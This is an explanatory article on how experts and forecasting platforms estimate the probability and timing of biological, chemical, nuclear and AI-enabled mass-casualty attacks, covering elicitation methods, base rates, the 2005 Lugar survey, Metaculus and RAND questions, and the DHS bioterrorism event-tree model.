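# Estimating the probability and timing of AI-enabled biological and other mass-casualty attacks: how the numbers are made and how to read their confidence

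## What a probability means for an event that has hardly ever happened

Governments, researchers and AI developers estimate how likely it is that someone will use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons to kill large numbers of people, and how soon. Nobody has records of engineered pandemics or terrorist nuclear bombs like the records of past fires that insurers use to price fire insurance, so researchers make most of these estimates by asking experts what they believe, turning the beliefs into numbers and combining them. The practice is older than modern AI, but it has drawn more attention since companies began testing whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help an attacker with biology.

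One such estimate, 0.3% a year, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity forecast the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The second figure is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened.

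### What an expert who answers "0.3%" is claiming

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* allows an expert's probability to be read as either a relative frequency or a degree of belief. For a 0.3% chance of the epidemic in 2028, only the degree of belief makes direct sense, because that year happens only once. A degree of belief, or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 stating how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. One way to interpret the number is as a bet. Someone who holds 0.3% should be indifferent between a prize that depends on the epidemic happening in 2028 and the same prize for drawing a red ball, blind, from an urn with 3 red balls in 1,000.

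Two experts can therefore give different probabilities without either having made a mistake. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority) explains that people with different knowledge and experience have different uncertainty. It adds that this applies even to supposedly hard data, because someone has to judge whether figures from one country or decade apply to another.

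A probability also doesn't show how well supported it is. Two people might both say 0.3%, one after years of study and the other after a minute's thought. They agree on the likelihood, meaning the chance of the event, but they should differ in confidence, which is a rating of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. If new evidence arrived, the person who had thought for a minute should be much readier to change their estimate. Governments have official scales of words for both likelihood and confidence.

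### How researchers get the number out of people

Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their uncertainty as numbers. Two papers from well outside weapons research illustrate one such procedure, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for doctors who plan trials in rare diseases and have data on very few past patients. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tests the whole procedure by comparing estimates of the future state of Australia's Great Barrier Reef with later measurements.

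The organisers first define the event, because "a human-caused epidemic" leaves open how many deaths are required, by when, and what counts as human-caused. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that asked 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but this is not the risk of a terrorist attack, because the question counted accidental leaks from laboratories as well as deliberate releases. Forecasters call the written rule that decides whether an event has happened its resolution criteria, and good ones are hard to write. Hemming and colleagues had the agencies that collect the reef data review their 14 questions, and two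 still turned out to be ambiguous. Another, on stranded turtles, could never be resolved because the method of counting changed partway through.

Next they choose the experts. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people with varied views, and warn that those keenest to take part may hold stronger opinions than those who decline. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had any useful relation to accuracy. Most groups of five to nine were more accurate than the typical individual, but pooling the answers of all 58 people who finished did not improve accuracy further.

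The briefing has to cover the evidence and how to put a number on a belief, since specialists often have little training in probability. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* lists habits to guard against, including overconfidence and base rate neglect, which means ignoring how often such events have happened before. Jiang and colleagues suggest a practice question, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, and a dossier of evidence for every expert. Hemming and colleagues, by contrast, gave past data only where a question needed it, because they worried that people would anchor on it, meaning stay too close to the first figure they saw.

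Each expert then answers the questions alone. For an unknown quantity, experts using IDEA give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within that range. Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organisers widen or narrow each range to match a common level. Hemming and colleagues used 80%. If an expert gave a best estimate of 10, a range of 5 to 20 and 60% confidence, the organisers would multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60, giving a new range of about 3.3 to 23.3. The result is a credible interval, a range that the expert believes contains the true value with the stated probability.

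For a yes-or-no event, the organisers can ask for the probability itself. Jiang and colleagues advise wording questions in terms of the expert's daily work, such as asking how many out of 20 patients like this one would recover. That advice is harder to apply to a forecast for 2028, because no virologist has experienced 20 comparable years, let alone the thousand or so that an answer of 0.3% calls for.

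Experts give reasons along with their numbers, and the organisers circulate both without names. This catches mistakes. One participant in a reef study estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, at 60 per survey tow, apparently confusing it with the percentage of coral cover. The participant cut the estimate to 0.6 during the discussion, closer to the measured value of 0.14.

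After the discussion, everyone answers again in private and may keep their first estimate. Of the 44 reef participants who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Hemming and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from answering a second time.

When probabilities are very small, the headline figure can depend heavily on how the experts' answers are combined. Suppose five experts say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3%. Their mean is about 1.3%, and most of that comes from the person who said 5%. The median is the middle expert's answer, while a reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean. People who quote "the experts' estimate" seldom mention whether it is a median or a mean.

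Finally, the organisers report the result, ideally with the question's wording, the respondents' reasons and the spread of their answers. The spread matters because a single headline figure can hide wide disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the headline figure was 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least a 200-fold difference.

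On the reef it was possible to find out how good the numbers were. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so about 80% of a well-calibrated group's 80% intervals should contain the truth. The typical group managed 69% before the discussion and 77% after. (With only 13 questions to score, that improvement amounts to one more correct answer.)

Nobody can run this check on a forecast of 0.3% for 2028. Suppose one forecaster says 0.3%, another says 1.5%, and the event does not happen that year. That outcome had a probability of 99.7% on the lower forecast and 98.5% on the higher one. The ratio is 1.01, which is almost no evidence for either. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, as saying that checking predictions of rare events against the past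 yields little signal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that even in medicine nobody can ensure that elicited beliefs are accurate, though their doctors eventually get trial data.

### From an annual risk to a deadline

Annual risk is the probability that the event happens within one given year. People making plans usually care about longer periods. If the annual risk is p and never changes, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event within n years is what remains:

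1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.3% a year this comes to about 3% over ten years, and at 1.5% to about 14%. Simple multiplication is close enough when the total is small. It drifts upward over longer periods, and would eventually pass 100%. Teams in a 2022 forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, did this conversion for natural epidemics. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which several of them extended to a probability of about 20% to 24% by 2100. Multiplying by 78 years would have given 23% to 27%. (The likeness to the other 0.3% is a coincidence. These teams were counting natural outbreaks that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years.)

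The formula's result of 3% over ten years assumes that every later year carries the same risk as 2028. The experts in the 2025 study gave a figure for 2028 but never made that assumption. If the risk changes from year to year, the probability over n years is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. The table shows the result for four invented paths.

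| Annual risk | Chance within 10 years | Year when the running total passes 10% | Year when it passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% every year | 3.0% | 36th | 231st |
| 1.5% every year | 14.0% | 7th | 46th |
| 0.3% at first, then 0.1 percentage points more each year | 7.3% | 13th | 35th |
| 1.5% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 9.4% | 12th | never |

The rising and constant paths both start at 0.3%, so a survey question about only the first year cannot distinguish them. But the cumulative probability reaches 10% about 23 years sooner on the rising path.

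The last column gives the median year, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is a reasonable summary for things that people expect sooner or later, such as an AI system passing a particular test, but a poor one for an epidemic that may never come. At a constant 0.3% from 2028 onwards, the median year is 2258, though nobody who answers 0.3% is trying to predict anything about 2258. The falling path, which might describe a world where defences keep improving, has no median year, because the running total levels off at about 14% and the event most likely never happens. A forecaster could still report the median among the cases in which it does happen, which is the seventh year, but a careless reader would take that for an expected date.

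Doubt about the rate itself can have the same effect. Suppose an expert thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 3% every year and an even chance that it is zero, because some undiscovered obstacle makes the event impossible. The expert's probability for the coming year is then 1.5%. Over fifty years, a known annual risk of 1.5% would build up to 53%, but this expert should say 39%, and should never go above 50% for any deadline. Two people can therefore give the same probability for next year but different probabilities for the next fifty years. It is safer to ask for the chance by each of several fixed dates, and for the chance that the event never happens, than to compute them from a one-year estimate.

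### What eighty empty years can tell a forecaster

Experts estimating an annual risk often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a chosen class have happened in the past. Williams reports no suspected biological attack that killed at least 100,000 people, so the base rate for such attacks over the last 80 years is zero. Zero is a bad forecast, because someone who gives an event a probability of exactly zero can't raise it later, whatever evidence turns up.

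Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no serious side effects. They usually use the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30: after n observations without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If the annual risk is p, the chance of 80 years in a row without an event is (1 − p)^80. This equals 5% when p is about 3.7%, close to the 3.75% that the rule gives (3/80). At any higher risk, 80 years without an event would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, while any lower risk is compatible with the record.

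The chance of going 80 years without an event is 79% if the annual probability is 0.3%, and 30% if it is 1.5%, so such a record would not be surprising at either rate. But the chance of at least one event in ten years is about 11 percentage points higher at the higher rate.

The rule of three gives an upper limit but no best guess. The rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, does give one. After s events in n years, it puts the probability for the next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 80 years, this is 1/82, or about 1.2%. The formula assumes that, before looking at any data, every annual risk from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. Hardly anyone believes that about attacks on this scale. Someone who began by thinking high risks very unlikely would get an estimate well below 1.2%, and it could be as low as 0.3%. But such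 an estimate would depend much more on the starting belief than on the 80 years of data.

Both rules also assume that the annual probability was the same in all 80 years. Laboratories in the 1950s arguably could not have built such a weapon, in which case the absence of attacks in those years tells us nothing about the risk today. Dropping the first 40 years raises Laplace's figure to 2.4% and the ceiling to about 7.2%. Excluding irrelevant years is sensible, but it leaves even less data for the estimate.

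*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. The cause of an epidemic is often hard to establish, so the count of human-caused epidemics, accidents included, may not be zero. Righetti lists the 1977 Russian flu as a potential accidental release, and Williams mentions that it may stay unclear whether the Covid virus escaped from a laboratory. The 2022 tournament dealt with this by having a panel of experts judge each outbreak, so that one with a 30% chance of a laboratory origin would count as 0.3 of an event. If just one epidemic in 80 years was human-caused, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2.4% a year instead of 1.2%.

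### The record of attacks, and which of them to count

Righetti describes bioterrorist attacks as very rare, and there are few well-known chemical or biological cases. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Someone posted anthrax in letters in the United States in 2001, and the suspect was one person. In Germany, a jihadist produced the poison ricin for use in a small bomb. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, but a government ran it. Righetti says the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, people rarely attempt it.

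The base rate depends on which events the reference class includes. Williams describes forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreeing about whether to count only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon, to add attempted and suspected uses, or even to add cases where a group would have used such a weapon if it could have obtained one. Most counted events that would have met the resolution criteria of the question they were answering, which gave a base rate of zero for nearly every question about biological weapons. The exception was state use that killed at least 1,000 people, for which forecasters counted Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War and sometimes the siege of Caffa in the fourteenth century or colonial powers' use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples.

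The starting date affects the estimate as much as the definition does. For state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, a forecaster who looks back 80 years from 2026 starts just after the Second World War, finds no attacks, and gets 1.2% from Laplace's rule. Looking back 90 years and counting the Japanese campaign as a single event gives 2.2%.

Widening the reference class to include failed plots gives the forecaster a usable count of attempts. But the forecaster must then also judge what share of attempts would end in 100,000 deaths, and so far none has.

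## Forecasts with a deadline: the 2005 Lugar survey and later public forecasts

With so few attacks to count, researchers can instead ask well-informed people for the probability of an attack by a fixed date, then see whether one happens. Richard Lugar, the Indiana Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did this in late 2004 and early 2005. He asked about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks within five and ten years. Both deadlines have passed, so his survey is one of the few such estimates that anyone can compare with events.

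### Eighty-five experts and four kinds of weapon

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) sent the questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and nonproliferation. Eighty-five replied, including the former CIA director James Woolsey, the nuclear weapons scientist Siegfried Hecker and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear arms. Lugar recruited from the political left and right, wrote to several dozen experts abroad, and left out officials then serving in the US administration. He cautioned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll".

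The wording differed by weapon. The nuclear question covered "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world, by any attacker. The biological and chemical questions covered a major terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities", without defining "numerous". The radiological question covered a terrorist attack with a dirty bomb (a device that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) that "affects a major portion of a city", even if nobody died.

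| Type of attack | 5 years, median | 5 years, average | 10 years, median | 10 years, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The experts behind these figures disagreed extremely. On a chemical attack within ten years, three answered 0% and three answered 100%. Four thought a nuclear attack within ten years was certain. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, estimated the individual answers from Lugar's bar charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation. Lugar didn't collect the experts' reasoning, so nobody can say much about what explains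 the rest.

The reviewers also noticed that about 12% of all the answers fell between 50% and 59%, against about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges, which suggests that many people answered 50%. Some of them may have meant "I have no idea". If so, their answers raised the averages even though they didn't really believe that an attack was as likely as not.

The five-year and ten-year answers are also hard to reconcile. The median for a chemical attack is 15% over both periods, which would leave no chance of a first attack in years six to ten if a single expert had given both answers. The average rises from 20.1% over five years to 30.5% over ten, but a constant annual risk would raise it to 36%. Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts underestimated the ten-year risk, but uncertainty about the annual rate could also explain the gap. An expert who is unsure of the rate should treat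 five years without an attack as evidence that it is low, and should therefore give a ten-year figure below 36%.

### The chance of at least one attack

The survey's best-known numbers, which aren't in the table, are for the combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons. Lugar wrote that this risk was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. The questionnaire had no question about the combined risk, so someone must have calculated these figures afterwards.

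The usual method is the one that turns an annual risk into a ten-year risk, with weapons in place of years. Suppose three kinds of attack have probabilities a, b and c, and suppose they are independent, meaning that news of one would not change the probability of the others. The chance of at least one is then

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

A fourth weapon adds a fourth factor to the multiplication. With Lugar's five-year medians, the chance of no attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 52%, so the chance of at least one is about 48%. With the ten-year medians, the chance of at least one is 67%.

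Combining the medians for all four weapons gives 48% and 67%, which is close enough to the headline 50% and 70% if Lugar was rounding. So Booker and colleagues are too strict in saying that no combination of the averages or medians produces the headline figures. Combining the averages for nuclear, biological and radiological attacks, without chemical, comes just as close, at 51% and 71%. Including chemical raises those to 61% and 80%. The four medians are the most likely source because Lugar's text lists all four weapons just before the headline figures, but the survey report doesn't show the calculation.

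The 70% figure includes dirty bombs, and without them the ten-year medians combine to 46%. A dirty bomb might kill few people or none, so the 70% does not estimate the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

Lugar warned that the risks were not independent and that compounding them alone would not give the true figure. The most obvious links between them make the combined risk smaller than the compounded figure. A wealthy and competent terrorist group, or a government that lost control of its arsenals, would raise several of the risks at once. This positive dependence concentrates the attacks in fewer possible futures and leaves more futures with no attack.

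Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable group emerges during the decade. If it does, the four risks are independent of one another and each is double its ten-year median, which makes them 40%, 40%, 30% and 80%. If it doesn't, all four are zero. Each weapon's overall probability still matches the experts' median, but the chance of at least one attack is 47%, down from 67% when the risks are fully independent. With the strongest possible dependence it would be 40%, the same as the chance of a dirty bomb, because every other attack would happen only in futures that also had a dirty bomb.

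Dependence can also be negative. A first attack might provoke a crackdown that prevents the others, or a group might put all its money into one weapon. If no two kinds of attack could happen in the same decade, the probabilities would add up to 95%. So the ten-year medians are consistent with any combined risk from 40% to 95%. If positive dependence outweighs negative, as Lugar seems to have assumed in his warning, the combined risk is at most 67%, and "as much as 70%" is a fair description of it.

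Disagreement among experts has the same effect as positive dependence. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of two kinds of attack, another gives 50% to each, and both consider the two kinds independent. The average for each kind is 30%, which compounds to a 51% chance of at least one attack. But the first expert's own chance of at least one attack is 19% and the second's is 75%, which average 47%. Experts who worried about one weapon in 2005 probably worried about the others, so compounding the group's averages overstates what the group believed on average. Booker and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers under an anonymous label, which would let anyone do the calculation person by person.

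Most later writers dropped the warnings. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey, and only 14 of them explicitly criticise its methods or results. Of the 94 that quote its figures, 14 mention how widely the answers varied. Digges (2005) reported the 70% for Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group that took part in the survey. The article's original web address, listed in an appendix published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), refers to a 70 percent chance of "a nuclear terrorist act", but the experts' average for a nuclear attack of any kind was 29.2%. Even Righetti, in a careful report on AI and bioterrorism, writes that the experts estimated a 50% likelihood of a CBRN attack within five years, although Lugar never asked them for that number and qualified it with "as high as".

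### Whether an attack had happened by 2015

Booker and colleagues state that none of the attacks in the survey has occurred since 2005. This is plainly right for nuclear explosions and dirty bombs, but for chemical weapons it depends on what counts as an attack.

In 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off a series of chlorine truck bombs. The bombings killed dozens of people, though most seem to have died from the explosions rather than the gas. A literal reader could answer yes to Lugar's five-year question, because these were terrorist attacks that used a toxic chemical and inflicted numerous fatalities, but someone who thinks the chemical itself must cause the deaths would answer no.

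In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the US government's count. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government. A government's attack on a rebel-held area doesn't fit a question about terrorists, but it does fit the summary at the front of Lugar's report, which describes the risk of an attack with weapons of mass destruction "against a city or other target somewhere in the world".

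How well the 70% forecast did therefore depends on how an attack is defined. A sceptic who put the risk at 5% in 2005 would have implied a 95% chance of no attack, compared with 30% for the survey's headline forecast. If neither Iraq nor Syria counts, the record favours the sceptic by about 3 to 1. If either one counts, it favours the headline forecast by 14 to 1. The question would have been settled in advance if the questionnaire had specified who must carry out the attack and how the victims must die.

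### What an expired forecast teaches

The comparison with the sceptic uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecast gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability that the other gave to it. Readers multiply their earlier odds between the two forecasts by this ratio. Suppose a reader in 2005 found Lugar's 50% for five years and a forecast near zero equally credible. On the strict reading, no attack happened in those five years. Lugar's forecast gave that outcome a 50% probability and the other gave it almost 100%, so the reader's odds go from 1:1 to about 1:2. That still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the 50% forecast was the better one.

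The ten-year deadline adds less evidence than it seems to, because it includes the five years already counted. A forecast of 50% for five years and 70% for ten implies a 40% chance of an attack in the second five years if the first five are quiet. It therefore gives ten quiet years a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the 30% left by the ten-year forecast alone. Counting the deadlines as two separate failures would give 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and make the experts look twice as bad as they should.

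Booker and colleagues also call the experts' predictive ability poor. They apply Lugar's five-year figures to four consecutive periods ending in 2025 and conclude that the great majority of experts should have answered below 10%. But the experts gave forecasts only for 2005 to 2015. The verdict is also too harsh on the figures for individual weapons. By Booker and colleagues' own calculation, the average nuclear answer implied a 61% chance of fifteen years without a nuclear attack, so the absence of one does little to refute it. As an illustration, they combined the experts' answers with the fact that no nuclear attack had occurred, and the average five-year nuclear risk fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%. Their criticism is much stronger when applied to the combined figures, or to the four people who were wrongly certain of a nuclear attack by 2015.

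When a deadline passes without an attack, that is stronger evidence against forecasts that gave an attack a higher probability. It counts against a forecast of probability p, relative to one near zero, by a factor of 1/(1 − p). That factor is 10 for a 90% forecast, 2 for a 50% forecast and about 1.1 for a 10% forecast.

Today's experts give annual rates so low that testing them by waiting is impractical. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI reached a certain level of skill. A century without such an epidemic has a probability of 74% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one, so it would favour the lower rate by only about 3.4 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of evidence, would take almost 250 years without an epidemic. A single year with an epidemic would favour the higher rate by 5 to 1, cancelling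 the evidence from 133 years without one. These calculations assume that the rates stay fixed, which is unlikely for a risk that depends on AI.

### Metaculus on bioterrorism

Public forecasting websites ask many dated questions and publish the results. On one such site, Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it later, and the site combines the answers into a "community prediction". In June 2016, Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016) included a question on whether there would be an attack using a genetically engineered virus by 2020. Eighty-one people took part, and the community prediction was 32%, or roughly 10% a year. The question resolved as No.

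So did others in the series. The Metaculus community gave 29% to reports of a terrorist group obtaining a viable sample of a biological weapon, 15% to a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020, and 5% to a bioterror attack on crops or livestock by 2020. The 32% looks odd beside the 29%, since an attacker normally has to obtain a weapon before using it, but the question about a sample resolved a year earlier and covered only terrorist groups.

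All four questions resolved No, but this doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated. The four probabilities add up to 0.81, so the forecasts implied less than one event on average. If the questions were independent, the chance of four Noes would be 0.68 × 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 39%. Positive dependence between them, which seems likely, would make it higher. The outcome slightly favors a forecaster who had said 1% to every question over the crowd.

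Metaculus scores amount to the same comparison. The baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, and the score is averaged over the time the question was open. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the correct answer scores 100. The community scored 42.3 on the engineered virus question, while a steady forecast of 1% would have scored about 99. The difference between two forecasters' scores on a question is 100 times the base-2 logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so a difference of 100 points means a ratio of 2 to 1.

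Forecasts in the series also depended heavily on the adjective used to describe the attack. The Metaculus community forecast, from 132 people, was a 50% chance of a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025. For a "devastating" attack by the same date, the median in Anthony's *Pandemic series* question was 15%, from 131 people. In late 2024 both questions were closed and awaiting resolution. A No on the first would halve that forecast's credibility relative to a forecast near zero, as the same result did for Lugar's five-year headline figure, while a No on the second would make little difference.

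Some forecasts give a date instead of a probability. The median forecast from fifteen Metaculus users was September 2045 for the first biological attack on crops or livestock to cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with a range from December 2031 to April 2067. No one can score the median for another two decades.

### The RAND question, and why its answer is lower

The research organisation RAND runs a public forecasting site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, participants estimate the probability of such an event before 1 January 2030. In mid-December 2025 the consensus was 7%, or about 1.8% a year over the remaining four years. One participant had answered 5%, and another, on a separate page of the site, had answered 50%.

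The question covers accidents as well as attacks, and diseases of animals and plants as well as people, so this is not a forecast of terrorism. A human disease outbreak counts if the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a public health emergency of international concern and a credible body attributes the outbreak to bioengineering. The WHO can declare such an emergency when few people have died, as it did over polio in 2014. For plants, the criteria require only that one of three international bodies announce a new disease outbreak.

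A forecaster who posts as Nicolò objected that this sets the bar "dramatically lower for plants", and that plant diseases might be far more likely than any other route to a Yes. In a longer comment on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, Nicolò called the deliberate use of a pandemic pathogen the least likely route, because a weapon that spreads uncontrollably is of little use to whoever releases it. To Nicolò, the main danger seemed to be an accidental release from a laboratory. If the other forecasters think similarly, very little of the 7% reflects the chance of an attack.

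Other parts of the criteria lower the number. Organisms that already exist in their current form outside a laboratory don't count, which would rule out an attack with an ordinary natural pathogen. Someone credible also has to establish that engineering was the cause, and Nicolò points out that this could take months or years. Suppose the chance of an engineered outbreak before 2030 is 10%, and the chance that investigators identify it in time is 70%. The correct forecast is then 7%, which understates the 10% risk that people care about.

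The table compares this question with three others. The last row comes from the survey of 77 experts and superforecasters by Parry and colleagues, which came after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study and produced the same median, 0.3%.

| Forecast | Do accidents count? | Smallest harm that counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, biological attack | No | "Numerous fatalities" | 20% in ten years (median) |
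| Metaculus, synthetic biological weapons | No | 100 people infected | 25% by 2030 |
| RAND, bioengineered event | Yes | An official declaration or announcement | 7% by 2030 |
| Parry and colleagues, human-caused outbreak | Yes | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028 (median) |

In the last two rows, RAND's 1.8% a year is six times the other figure, 0.3%, but the two groups might agree completely about the risks. RAND's question includes plant diseases and emergencies with few deaths, so it ought to get a higher answer than one that requires 100,000 deaths.

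The 25% comes from Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), and it is harder to reconcile with RAND's 7%. An attack could infect 100 people without becoming an international emergency, especially if the disease didn't spread from person to person. So both figures could be right if no more than 28% of such attacks would meet RAND's criteria (7 divided by 25). But at 28%, attacks would account for the whole 7%, leaving nothing for accidents, animals or plants, and Nicolò expected most of the danger to come from accidents. The criteria can therefore explain part of the gap, and the rest is probably real disagreement between the two groups of forecasters. Outdated forecasts may also contribute, because the Metaculus question opened in 2019 and not everyone updates their forecasts.

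### Predictions about the first AI-enabled attack

None of these questions mentions AI. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

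These nine predictions describe how an attack would happen, so they apply only if one does. Ten years without an attack would leave them all untested, but would count at least slightly against a forecast of 7%. If an attack did happen, investigators could check all nine predictions against it and learn much more than they could by checking a single probability. The list is therefore a useful complement to a dated forecast but can't replace one, because someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs to know how likely an attack is.

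That likelihood is still disputed. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), many anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

Checking the predictions will also require a rule for what "AI-enabled" means. As chatbots become ordinary tools, almost any attacker will have used one for something, such as translating a web page. A strict rule would count only attacks that would have failed without AI, but investigators may never be able to establish that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which forecasters gave one probability for a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of humanity, and another for a catastrophe on that scale directly caused by AI. Forecasters could still disagree about whether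 a pandemic that a person started with a chatbot's help was "directly caused" by AI.

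## The US government's bioterrorism risk assessment and the problem of an adversary who chooses

Lugar's experts and the forecasters on Metaculus gave one probability for a whole attack. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead broke a biological attack into steps, asked experts how likely each step was, and had a computer multiply the answers. DHS called the result the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment and planned a new version every two years.

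In 2004 the White House ordered regular bioterrorism risk assessments to guide spending on biodefence, and officials told DHS that they wanted biological agents (germs and toxins) grouped by risk. The 2006 assessment covered 28 agents. Its results are classified, so the public knows the method mainly through a critical review that DHS commissioned from the National Research Council, published in 2008. One chapter of the review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes the model in detail.

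### How the event tree worked

DHS borrowed its main tool, the event tree, from studies of nuclear reactor safety. The tree starts from a single point and forks wherever events could go more than one way. A branch is one path through the forks to a successful attack. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps along it, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

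In a small invented tree, a group has a 10% chance of attempting an attack in a given year and can use method A or method B, but not both.

| Branch | Group attempts an attack | Chooses this method | Is not stopped | Succeeds if not stopped | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 2.4% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |

The annual risk of a successful attack is 2.9%. The probabilities of the two branches can be added here, unlike those for Lugar's four weapons, because the group uses only one method. The other 97.1% consists of no attempt (90%), an attempt that the authorities stop (4.2%) and an attempt that fails for other reasons (2.9%).

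The DHS tree had 17 stages. Five were chances for the United States to detect or stop the attack, and the other twelve were choices by the attacker, such as how often to attack, what to target and which agent to use. Each agent could in theory have up to 350 million paths through the tree, but many ended early, and the largest tree DHS reported for one agent had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion, even assuming the attacker had chosen that agent.

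The probabilities at the forks, thousands for each agent, all came from elicited judgement. For each, a group of experts agreed on an expected value and apparently also gave a range, which DHS converted into a probability distribution. The computer then drew 500 sets of probabilities from these distributions and solved the tree for each set. According to the National Research Council's committee, most of the experts worked for Battelle, the contractor that built the model. In a sharp reply to a draft of the committee's review, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had supplied the judgements about terrorists.

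The committee thought the ranges were wasted effort, because only their averages affect the final answer. If experts think a group using method A is equally likely to have a 30% or a 70% chance of success, the annual risk for branch A is still 2.4%. But averages alone no longer give the exact risk when one unknown affects several forks. Suppose the group is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled group has an 80% chance of not being stopped and, if it isn't, a 70% chance of success. For an unskilled group, those chances are 40% and 30%. The averages still match the table, but the annual risk for branch A rises to 2.7%.

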